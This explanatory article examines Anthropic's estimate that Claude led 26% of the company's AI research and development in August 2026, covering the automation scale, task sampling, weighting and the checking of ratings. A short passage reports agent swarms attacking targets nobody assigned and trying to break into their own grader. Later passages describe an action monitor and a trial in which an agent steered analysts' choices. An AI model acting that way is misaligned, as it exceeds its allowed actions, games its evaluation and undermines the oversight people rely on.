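# Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research and development, February to August 2026

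## What Anthropic reported in September 2026

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development (AI R&D) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI R&D is the research and engineering that goes into making new AI models. The estimate appears in Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power.

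### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, engineers first collect and filter very large amounts of text, code and other material. A training run on thousands of chips then repeatedly adjusts the numerical settings inside the model until its output fits the material well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), distinguishes two stages of training. The first, pretraining, produces a raw model, which researchers can judge by how well it compresses the information in text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. In this stage the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

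Much of the work happens around the training runs. Researchers test ideas in small experiments before trying them in a large run. They also run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Engineers maintain the infrastructure, meaning the clusters of chips and the software that keeps a run going when a machine fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from earlier in 2026, divides all this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

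An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Anthropic's staff began by asking early chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the answers into their own files. From 2025 coding agents could write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. In one example from Anthropic's own operations, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little more than a few lines of text. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would normally have expected two to three days.

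If agents took over every part of this process, the result would be recursive self-improvement: an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the term more loosely for a process already under way, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Recursive self-improvement had started in this looser sense by the summer of 2026, but the September figures confirm that it had not started in the strict sense.

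### The headline figures

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement in a task to AI working with no human in the loop. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the measured AI R&D work in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the level "collaborates" or higher. At "collaborates", Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the measured work.

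The 26% of the work that Claude led is included in the more than 90% on which it collaborated with humans. Reuters, in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, wrote that AI "also collaborated" on the larger share, so a reader could easily think the two figures were separate. Claude collaborated without leading on between 64% and 74% of the work, and AI gave only minor help or none on less than 10%.

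Reports differ slightly on the starting point. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026) and the financial journalist 杨 (*Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*) give under 1% in February, while Reuters gave 1% in March. The later date would shorten the rise from six months to five but barely change its size.

These numbers are Anthropic's estimates of its own work, made using its own model. Staff sampled tasks from the company's internal records for July 2026. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. The 26% figure is therefore a judgment about thousands of varied tasks rather than a count of hours or finished projects.

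### Who wrote the post, and why it appeared then

The post came from the Anthropic Institute, the company's unit for studying AI's effects on society. Anthropic set it up under co-founder Jack Clark, and its staff includes machine learning engineers and economists. AI-driven R&D is one of four areas in the institute's May 2026 research agenda, in which Anthropic (2026) promised to share what it learns from inside a frontier lab. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the September post and Clark guided the research, according to a detailed Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. Anthropic researchers developed the technical proof of concept, and outside experts joined a workshop to look for weaknesses in the proposed measurements.

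The occasion was Amodei's essay, published five days earlier, on Saturday 12 September. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that the essay was 3,800 words long and came within days after an Anthropic employee resigned over the safety of the technology.

Amodei argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two developments had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Second, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, a swarm of the company's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to break into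 the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm, and he notes that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei does not ask for a halt to training. He grants that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could learn little about the dangers from them. Current models do show such behavior, and Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of studying it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

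His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

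An agreement of this kind needs numbers that outsiders can check, and Anthropic tried to supply some in its September post. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's aim to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Developers already publish test scores for finished models, but those scores don't show how much of the development work AI did, who was watching it or where the computing power went. Anthropic also described its methods so that other developers could measure themselves in the same way, and it plans to have the embedded evaluators monitor key metrics such as these. It expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace.

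Until those evaluators have finished their work, the timing of the estimate is a reason for some caution, because the result supports a case that Anthropic's chief executive had just made in public. Anthropic also chose the measure, held the data and supplied the rater. A high figure advertises Claude, which Anthropic sells to other companies for much the same kind of engineering. These facts don't make the estimate wrong, but they make outside access more important than it would be for an ordinary benchmark score, which anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce.

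The post's two other measurements concern oversight and computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Monitoring software screened every action beforehand and, as KSL reported, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. 杨 rightly cautions that this is not the rate of errors or of dangerous behavior, since it counts only what the monitor stopped. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. Within the portion of AI R&D that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic describes these shares as conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. 凤凰网 points out that safety research tends to need less computing power than training does, so the 6% is a poor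 guide to total safety effort.

### Share of work, share of code and speed of progress

Coverage of the post tended to confuse the 26% with the share of code that Claude writes and with the speed at which AI improves. Anthropic's title may have encouraged this, because it refers to measurements of "the pace of AI development". The automation share, the record of oversight and the division of computing power describe how a company works, not how fast AI improves.

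The 26% figure describes how Claude and people divide responsibility within a task, and it cannot be converted into a share of the labor. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, a Ukrainian report, opens by saying that Claude carries out more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D. That understates Claude's share in one respect, because Claude also does large parts of the tasks on which it only collaborates, and overstates it in another, because a person still makes the request and supervises the result in the tasks that Claude leads.

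Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. This figure is far higher than 26% and dates from three months earlier, but the two are compatible because the 80% figure covers only code. If an engineer plans a change, breaks it into small pieces and corrects Claude on each one, Claude may write all the code, but the task still counts only as collaboration. Other parts of AI R&D, such as choosing which experiment to run for a week on the cluster, involve hardly any code.

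Speed of progress means how quickly the models improve, and a company can hand over a lot of work to AI without a matching gain in that speed. Suppose a researcher needs one day to prepare an experiment that then runs on the chips for three. If Claude does the preparation in an hour, it has led nearly all of the active work, but the total time only falls from four days to a little over three. Waiting for people can also slow progress. The Decoder reported, in its account of Anthropic's earlier essay, that human code review had already become the company's new bottleneck.

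The distinction matters for Amodei's argument that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI increasingly builds AI. A rise from under 1% to 26% is evidence that the supposed cause was present and growing, but it doesn't measure how much faster progress became as a result. Estimating that requires evidence about the models, such as the record of pretraining results over time that Kaplan published in December, or a direct study of the company, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

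## The six-level scale and what "leads" means

The scale behind the 26% comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a newsletter article published on 17 June 2026, three months before Anthropic's post. In it, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a detailed list of the tasks that make up AI R&D and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automated it. Epoch AI notes that its newsletter gives the writers' views, not necessarily those of the whole organization. Anthropic adopted the scale but drew up its own, much longer list of tasks.

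### A task list for AI research

The three researchers wanted a better basis for forecasts. Many experts try to predict when AI will fully automate AI research, because they expect this to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Forecasters usually extend the trend of something easy to measure. *Situational Awareness*, a well-known forecast, extended the trend in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Another, *AI 2027*, extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the nonprofit METR measures by the time a skilled person would need. Both quantities are related to AI's ability to do research, but neither measures it directly. Epoch AI points out that METR's test tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with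 no clear criterion for success.

Economists who study automation in other fields usually start from O*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks and skills each involves. They have used it to estimate how many workers' jobs language models could affect and how much AI might add to economic growth. The database is too coarse for AI research. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of the 15 tasks listed is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. If an economist marked that task as half automated, nobody could tell whether AI was writing the code, watching the training runs or choosing the experiments.

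Epoch AI's researchers therefore compiled a list of tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. The category "Run", for example, covers carrying out training runs and putting models into service. Its input might be a benchmark with all the software needed to use it, and its output would be the final results. "Run" has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping the clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. The subcategories are divided into individual tasks, of which the whole list has more than sixty. The researchers considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but a task such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times, and some tasks would not have fitted anywhere.

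They split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They went into particular detail on tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do on them.

Splitting tasks makes the list more informative, but it also changes any percentage computed from it. Suppose Claude writes the code for an experiment almost unaided, while a researcher decides what the experiment should test. If the list treats this as one task, it counts as collaboration and Claude leads none of it, but if the list splits it into two tasks of equal weight, Claude leads half. The work is the same either way, so a figure such as 26% has a definite meaning only for a particular list.

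### The levels and the human's part in each

Anthropic calls the ratings automation levels and abbreviates them as AL0 to AL5. The names and descriptions below follow Epoch AI.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Looks something up, offers ideas or polishes a write-up now and then | The whole task, in the same way as before |
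| AL2 | Assists | Makes parts of the task noticeably faster or better | Drives most of the task and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large parts of the task under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4 | Leads | Does most of the task from start to finish after a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

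Up to AL2, a person does the task and AI helps. From AL3 up, AI may do most of the work, and the levels differ mainly in how many decisions a person still makes.

Anthropic's version has a stricter top level. Epoch AI allows a little human involvement at AL5, while Anthropic's version, as 凤凰网 describes it, allows none. If an engineer glanced at the output of an otherwise automatic process once a week, the process could count as autonomous under Epoch AI's wording but not Anthropic's. The stricter wording makes it somewhat easier for Anthropic to report that none of its work had reached AL5.

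凤凰网 also likens the scale to the one for self-driving cars, but the comparison is misleading at level 4. A level 4 car can drive only in certain places or conditions, but within them it needs nobody to watch it or take over. At AL4, somebody still supervises Claude and approves what it produces.

### A failed data pipeline at four levels

Anthropic illustrates AL4 with the overnight failure of a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects and processes data. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and deals with any new faults. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

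The same repair would fall at a different level if the work were divided differently. At AL2, the engineer might paste an error message into a chat window and ask Claude what it means, and later have Claude draft a few lines of the repair. This saves time, but the engineer still finds the cause, checks every line and runs the tests.

At AL3, the engineer gives Claude whole pieces of the job, one after another. Claude searches the logs and lists possible causes, and the engineer picks the most likely one. Claude then writes a fix, and the engineer decides which tests to run and what to do if one fails. Claude may be doing most of the work, but it needs a person's decision to move from one piece to the next.

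At AL4, Claude makes those intermediate decisions. It chooses which cause to pursue and how to respond when a test exposes a new fault. The engineer can step in if Claude goes astray, but otherwise decides only that the pipeline needs fixing and, at the end, whether the repair is good enough to put into use. 吕 describes the human's part at this level as supervision, checking and the final decision.

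At AL5, Claude would notice that the pipeline had stopped, repair it and put the new version into service without anyone handing it the report or reviewing the repair first. The staff might learn about it afterward from a log. The technical work could be identical to the work at AL4. But as long as an engineer has to approve the repair before it goes into use, a human is in the loop and the task stays at AL4, even if the engineer has approved the last hundred repairs unchanged.

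A company can therefore keep a task at AL4 by requiring human approval, however capable its model becomes. Dropping that requirement could move the task to AL5 without any improvement in the model. The rating alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had no AL5 work in August because of Claude's limits, the company's approval requirement, or both.

### How the published shares fit together

In Anthropic's figures for August, 26% of the work is at AL4, at least 64% is at AL3 and none is at AL5. The rest, under 10%, is spread across AL0, AL1 and AL2. AI may still have been quite useful there, because AL2 includes tasks in which AI makes a real difference to some parts.

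The median level of automation across all the measured work was AL3, so in August 2026 a person still directed Claude closely in the typical piece of AI R&D at Anthropic.

Wheatley says a shift from AL3 to AL4 matters because AI would then make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. This is true of only some tasks, because a level describes who makes the decisions within a task, not how much depends on them. Repairing a pipeline and choosing a research direction would both count as AL4 if Claude led them, so the total could rise substantially through repairs alone.

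### Ranking the levels without averaging them

The six levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Claude does more at AL4 than at AL3, but the scale doesn't measure how much more. Readers can use the ratings to rank tasks, find the median level or count how many tasks reach a given level, but averaging them gives a number with no clear meaning.

Anthropic's choice to publish the share of work at or above a level was sound because, unlike an average, that share doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered. If company A has all its work at AL3, and company B has half at AL2 and half at AL4, both average 3. But someone who thinks the last steps are the hardest could just as well number the six levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10. Company A would still average 3, but company B would now average 4 with no change in its work. Under either numbering, the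 share of work at AL4 or above is 0% for company A and 50% for company B.

The 26% share changes only when work crosses one threshold on the scale. Claude could take over much more of the labor within AL3 without raising the share, and a small improvement could move many tasks across the threshold at once.

The steps also differ in kind. At AL4 the human no longer directs the separate parts of a task, and at AL5 the human no longer checks the result, so an error can do damage before anyone sees it. The time that tasks took to move from AL3 to AL4 is therefore a poor guide to how long the move to AL5 will take. That move might be quick if engineers already approve nearly everything, or the company might never allow it. AI could also have a large effect on AI progress before reaching AL5. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, start well before AI research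 is fully automated, since AI would probably already be giving researchers substantial help.

### Where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins

Epoch AI and Anthropic also seem to differ slightly over AL4. Epoch AI says AI at this level completes most of the task, while in 凤凰网's account of Anthropic's version, AI *can* complete most of it. If raters go by ability, a task may reach AL4 while staff still do much of it themselves, but the same task stays at AL3 or lower if they go by normal practice. For example, Claude showed that it could lead a repair when it found the cause of the crashing training jobs in about two hours, but one success doesn't show how often Claude succeeds at such repairs or how often engineers let it try.

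Anthropic's statement that Claude "led" 26% of the work seems to describe what Claude did. The ratings support that reading, since they were based partly on evidence of how people and AI had carried out the tasks. But the definition of "leads" includes the word "can", so the figure could mean only that Claude was able to lead that work.

Raters who agreed on this point would still have to decide how many corrections an engineer can make before supervision becomes close direction. 吕 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the boundary between the two levels is subjective, and that comparing labs would require a common method and outside verification. The rating could also depend on task length, with a short task counting as AL4 and a longer one of the same kind as AL3. OpenAI announced in early September that it had reached its goal of an automated AI research intern, but 吕 writes that people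 still had to intervene frequently in tasks of more than four hours.

Errors at this boundary have a large effect on the 26% because so much of the work is at AL3. If a rater wrongly put one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4 and one in ten AL4 tasks at AL3, more tasks would move up than down, and a measured share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 20% or 21%. A rater reluctant to award AL4 could make the measured share too low. The figure of more than 90% counts both levels together, so it doesn't depend on this boundary.

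### Tasks that future AI may not need

Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that others could find better methods, such as using internal benchmarks. They also stress that even with a perfect list of tasks, somebody would still have to measure how AI performs on each one.

A harder problem is that the list describes how people do research now. Human researchers write memos to pass on their main findings, but AI systems might communicate with one another in some other way. If memo writing stayed on the list as a human task, the automated share would stay below 100% even after memos no longer mattered. A fixed list would also leave out any new tasks that appear, perhaps in checking the work of thousands of agents.

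For these reasons, Epoch AI expects it would be tricky to turn the ratings into a trend for forecasting. A forecaster would have to know which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion can begin, and nobody knows that yet. The researchers also raise the possibility that future AI will make progress in ways that hardly resemble human research. A list of today's tasks would then miss most of that progress. Anthropic's index has the same limitation, since its list describes the company's work in July 2026.

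## How the list of tasks was built and fixed

Anthropic built its task list from records of what its staff had done in July 2026, whereas Epoch AI's researchers relied on literature and brainstorming. Anthropic's list, called the task basket, is a fixed set of task categories that the company uses to compute its R&D Automation Index.

### From a week of messages to 378 categories

For each week of July, Anthropic randomly sampled 20% of the staff in the departments that build its models. A Claude research agent then used Slack and internal documents to reconstruct each sampled person's week and list the separate pieces of work they had done.

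Over the month this produced about 15,000 granular tasks. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic arranged them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. The other 164 are broader categories. For example, finding out why a coding evaluation crashed might go into a fine category for debugging evaluations, which would belong to a broader category for evaluations in general.

On average, a fine category covers about 40 of the sampled tasks. Each category gets a single automation level, so the result doesn't show differences among those 40. If Claude led 15 of them and only collaborated on the other 25, a rater would probably put the whole category at AL3, and none of the 15 would count toward the 26%.

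The sample is large enough to catch most everyday work, but it can miss rare work. If Anthropic drew new names each week, about 59% of eligible staff would have been sampled at least once in four weeks. A task that one person did once in July had only a one in five chance of entering the sample, and work that nobody did in July could not enter it. If a company starts a large pretraining run only a few times a year, a one-month sample could easily miss the decisions around it.

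Starting from records helps capture the dull tasks of AI research, such as chasing a colleague for access to a dataset, which people tend to forget when they brainstorm a list. But the list is specific to one company in one month. Epoch AI hoped that a task list would give researchers a common vocabulary, which developers could use in the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's 378 categories can't fully serve that purpose, because some wouldn't match another lab's work.

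### Why the list stays the same

After building the list, Anthropic kept it fixed for later measurements. Statistics offices do something similar for a consumer price index. They find out what households buy, weight each item by its share of spending, and then price the same basket every month. The index rises if bread gets more expensive, but not if households just buy more of it. In Anthropic's index, the task categories correspond to the goods and the automation levels to their prices.

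If the basket of tasks were not frozen, the index could rise even if Claude got no better at any task. The invented example below has four kinds of task. Between February and August, Claude advances by one level on three of them. The mix of work also changes over roughly the same period, because staff ask for more repairs now that repairs take less effort.

| Kind of task | Tasks per 100 in February | Tasks per 100 in July | Level in February | Level in August |
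|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed jobs | 15 | 30 | AL3 | AL4 |
| Writing code for experiments | 40 | 40 | AL3 | AL3 |
| Planning experiments | 30 | 20 | AL2 | AL3 |
| Interpreting results | 15 | 10 | AL2 | AL3 |

In August, Claude leads only the repairs. The share of work that Claude leads rises from 0% to 15% with February's mix of tasks and from 0% to 30% with July's, although the change in Claude's abilities is the same. If repairs grew to 45 tasks in every 100 by December and Claude improved no further, the share would be 45% with December's mix but still 30% with July's.

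Using July's mix instead of February's makes some increases look larger and others smaller. The share of work at AL3 or higher rises from 55% to 100% with February's mix, but only from 70% to 100% with July's. The effect depends on which tasks became more common and which threshold they crossed.

Economists know this as the difference between a Laspeyres index, which uses quantities from the start of a period, and a Paasche index, which uses quantities from the end. Anthropic's list is close to a Paasche index for the rise from February to August, because July is near the end of that period. For measurements after August, it will work as a Laspeyres index. Freezing the list therefore keeps later changes in the mix of work from affecting future comparisons, but it can't remove the effect of changes that had already happened by July.

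Such changes had probably been going on for some time. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth and studied data on their use of its coding agent, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of that study, reports that 27% of Claude-assisted work was work that staff would not otherwise have done. The similarity to the 26% in the index is a coincidence. The extra work included nice-to-have tools and fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that nobody had previously thought worth fixing. Papercut fixes made up 8.6% of tasks.

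Extra work of this kind can raise the automated share without reducing anyone's existing work. Suppose Claude leads 10 of the 100 tasks that a team has always done. The team then adds 30 small fixes, all led by Claude. Claude now leads 40 of 130 tasks, or 31%, but people still lead the same 90 tasks.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. This objection applies fully to the comparison with February, but it is too strong at least for an index with a fixed basket. If Claude moves from collaborating on a July category to leading it, the way the company does that kind of work has changed, however many new tasks it has added elsewhere.

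### How much each category counts

Anthropic's index needs a weight for each category, just as a price index gives rent more weight than salt because households spend more on it. 凤凰网's account gives the number of categories but not their weights. Anthropic could have weighted the categories equally, by the number of sampled tasks in each, or by the staff time each one takes.

If the categories were weighted equally, Claude led about 98 of the 378 fine categories in August (26%) and at most three in February (under 1%). If they were weighted by number of tasks, Claude led categories containing about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks in August, which could be many small categories or a few large ones.

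The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. In the example above, Claude leads one category in four, so equal weights give 25% for August, while July's task counts give 30%. Suppose a repair takes one hour of staff time, a piece of experiment code three, a plan six and an interpretation three. The 100 tasks then take 300 hours. Repairs, the category Claude leads, take 30 of those hours, so weighting by staff time gives 10%.

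Task counts also depend on how the research agent divided each week's work into tasks. An engineer who posts about five quick fixes in Slack may add five tasks to the list, while a colleague who spends the same week thinking about one change to the model's architecture may add one. Since quick, well-described fixes are the easiest work for an agent to take over, the automated share would probably be larger if measured in tasks than in hours.

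Staff time is closer to what most people mean by an amount of work, but a task loses weight once Claude takes it over, because people then spend less time on it. If a repair took four hours before Claude could lead it and takes one hour now, weighting by the old time would give Claude 31% of the work in the example, instead of 10%. The old time is the better basis for estimating how much former human labor Claude has taken over, but somebody would have to estimate it for each category, and that gets harder as people forget how long the work used to take.

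None of these weights corrects for the fact that some tasks matter far more than others.

### Scoring February with July's list

To find the February figure, Anthropic had to rate February's work using a list of tasks it drew up from July's work. 凤凰网 reports the result, under 1%, but not the procedure. The most natural method would be to search February's messages and documents for each of July's categories and rate the work found.

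Some categories might have no counterpart in February. A rater could put them at AL0, because AI did none of that work, or leave them out. The choice would barely affect the February figure, because Claude led almost nothing then, but it could greatly affect the rise. Suppose that all categories have equal weight and that 40 of the 98 Claude led in August covered work that nobody did in February. Of the 338 categories that existed in both months, Claude would then lead 58 in August, or 17%. The rest of the rise to 26% would come from new work that Claude led, not from work it had taken over from people.

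The list could also have the opposite problem of missing work that had disappeared by July. If Claude already led some tasks in February and engineers then replaced them with ordinary software, those tasks would be absent from the list and the February figure would be too low. The two shares are so far apart that only a large error of this kind could explain the whole rise. If the true February share were 5%, Claude's share would still have grown about fivefold in six months.

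Anthropic could settle most of this by drawing a second list of tasks from February's records with the same method. It could then rate both months on both lists and publish the four results. If Claude's share rose by similar amounts on the two lists, the change in the mix of work would hardly matter.

### Work that the basket leaves out

The research agent can list only work that somebody wrote about. Researchers also discuss ideas at a whiteboard or over lunch and think on the way home, and much of their judgment about what to try next may develop in these ways. People do nearly all of this unrecorded work themselves. If it made up a fifth of AI R&D and Claude led none of it, a measured share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 21%. Work by agents tends to leave detailed logs, but the research agent can list this work only if it reads the logs or a person mentions the work in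 a message or document.

Sampling people rather than agents introduces an error in the other direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The list will probably include the work of an agent that works for one engineer all afternoon, but the work of an agent that another agent started overnight might appear only as a single task, such as reading the morning report, or be missing entirely.

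This matters for Anthropic's finding that none of the measured work was fully autonomous, because fully autonomous work is the least likely to appear in employees' messages. If agents kept part of a cluster running throughout July without anyone having to think about it, a sample of employees could miss it. The absence of AL5 from the results is good evidence that Claude had not fully taken over the tasks that staff still discussed, but weaker evidence about the company's whole operation.

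The list was frozen in July, so it omits tasks that appear later. One likely source of new tasks is what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", in which employees monitor chains of Claude agents and build tools that make the agents' activity visible. The researchers describe this as a response to limited human attention, which has become the bottleneck for what agents can deliver. Reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the working week. July's list should include whatever meta-work people were already doing and writing about that month. If meta-work later doubles, its weight in the list will stay the same, and any new forms it takes will be missing.

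The index could then approach 100% while people at Anthropic remained fully occupied. Claude would be leading nearly all the work of July 2026, and the staff would be doing work that hardly existed then. Price indexes have a similar problem with new products, so statistics offices regularly replace the basket and link the new series to the old one in a month that both cover. Anthropic could do the same, though AI research changes so quickly that it might need a new basket every few months.

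The sample also excludes departments that don't build models. This fits the definition of AI R&D, but some of the excluded staff contribute to the next model, such as a lawyer who negotiates the purchase of training data or a security engineer who protects the clusters. Including such staff could raise or lower Claude's share, depending on how much of their work Claude leads. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was processing more contracts and closing more sales per representative as agents spread through the company.

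### Measures that need no list of tasks

Six months before Anthropic's post, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed more than a dozen metrics for the same purpose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They argue that most existing data comes from capability benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering and may not reflect what happens inside a company. Anthropic's index partly addresses this problem because it starts with work its staff did.

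Chan and colleagues advise companies to track how far automation has gone by looking at the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power and the capital share, which is the part of AI R&D spending that goes to capital such as computing equipment rather than to labor. An auditor could check payroll and purchase records without asking Claude to interpret anyone's messages, and the figures would not go out of date when the tasks changed. But the figures can also change for reasons other than automation. A company that bought more chips for a large training run would raise its capital share without handing any work to AI, and a fast-growing company might hire researchers even as agents took over much of their work.

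They also propose recording how researchers divide their time, which takes more effort but would correct several weaknesses of a fixed basket. New tasks would appear in the records as soon as people spent time on them. The hours would also show whether people spent less time on a task once Claude led it. If engineers spent as long supervising Claude's repairs as they once spent making the repairs themselves, a move from AL3 to AL4 would have saved no labor.

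Chan and colleagues also propose measuring the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. This would distinguish choosing a training method from making routine repairs, which no weighting by tasks or hours can do. They suggest reading this metric alongside the number of defects in AI-generated research, because they argue that a simultaneous rise in both would be reason for serious concern. They consider no single metric sufficient and expect people's role in AI R&D to shift toward checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. A basket of tasks from July 2026 would capture little of that shift, but records of researchers' time would show it clearly.

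Some of these figures are too commercially sensitive or too personal to publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share them only with auditors or key government officials. The same approach would work for the task basket. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed could inspect the 378 categories and their weights without publicly revealing what the company is working on. They could also draw a new sample of staff and agents and measure how much Claude's share changes when the list changes.

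## How Claude and staff rated the tasks

After settling the list, Anthropic had Claude assign each category to one of the six levels and asked employees for their own ratings as a check. The two sets of ratings matched fairly often, but they differed often enough that the estimated share of work at AL4 could be quite wrong.

### From evidence to a level

A Claude research agent gathered evidence on how people and AI at Anthropic did each kind of work. A separate copy of Claude, the judge model, then read the evidence and assigned an automation level. Employees rated categories in their own areas without seeing the evidence, and Anthropic compared their ratings with the judge's.

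For a category such as debugging evaluations, the evidence might include a Slack message in which a researcher complains about a crash, the instructions she gave an agent, and a record of the code change that fixed the crash. The judge has to work out from this evidence who made the decisions. An average category covers about 40 sampled tasks, so the judge also has to decide what is typical.

Splitting the job between two copies of Claude makes mistakes easier to trace, because a reviewer who doubts a rating can read the evidence and see whether the research agent missed something or the judge drew the wrong conclusion. But the judge has only the evidence that the research agent passes on. If two engineers work out the cause of a crash over lunch and one of them then asks Claude for the repair, the written record contains only a short request and a finished repair. That looks like AL4, although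 people did the hardest part.

Employees can correct for this because they remember the lunch. They would be less useful as a check if they read the research agent's account first. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favor, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, but employees who saw Claude's evidence before rating the tasks might well have been swayed too.

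The trial also shows how hard it can be to tell AL3 from AL4. The agent's preference seems to have determined many of the decisions, but the analysts formally made them, so a rater who looked only at who decided would say that the agent collaborated. If the same thing happens at Anthropic, some of the work rated AL3 is closer to AL4 than the records suggest, and the 26% understates Claude's influence.

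### How often Claude and staff agreed

According to Anthropic, the judge and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time and came within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees chose the same level 35% of the time.

Agreement within one level 97% of the time is easy to reach when more than 90% of the work is at two neighboring levels. Suppose two raters ignored the evidence and each assigned levels at random, independently of the other, in roughly the proportions Anthropic published for August: 26% at AL4, 65% at AL3 and 9% lower down, which we assume is all at AL2. They would both pick AL4 about 7% of the time, AL3 about 42% and AL2 about 1%, so they would match exactly about 50% of the time. They would be more than one level apart only when one picked AL4 and the other AL2, which would happen about 5% of the time, so they would agree within one level about 95% of the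 time.

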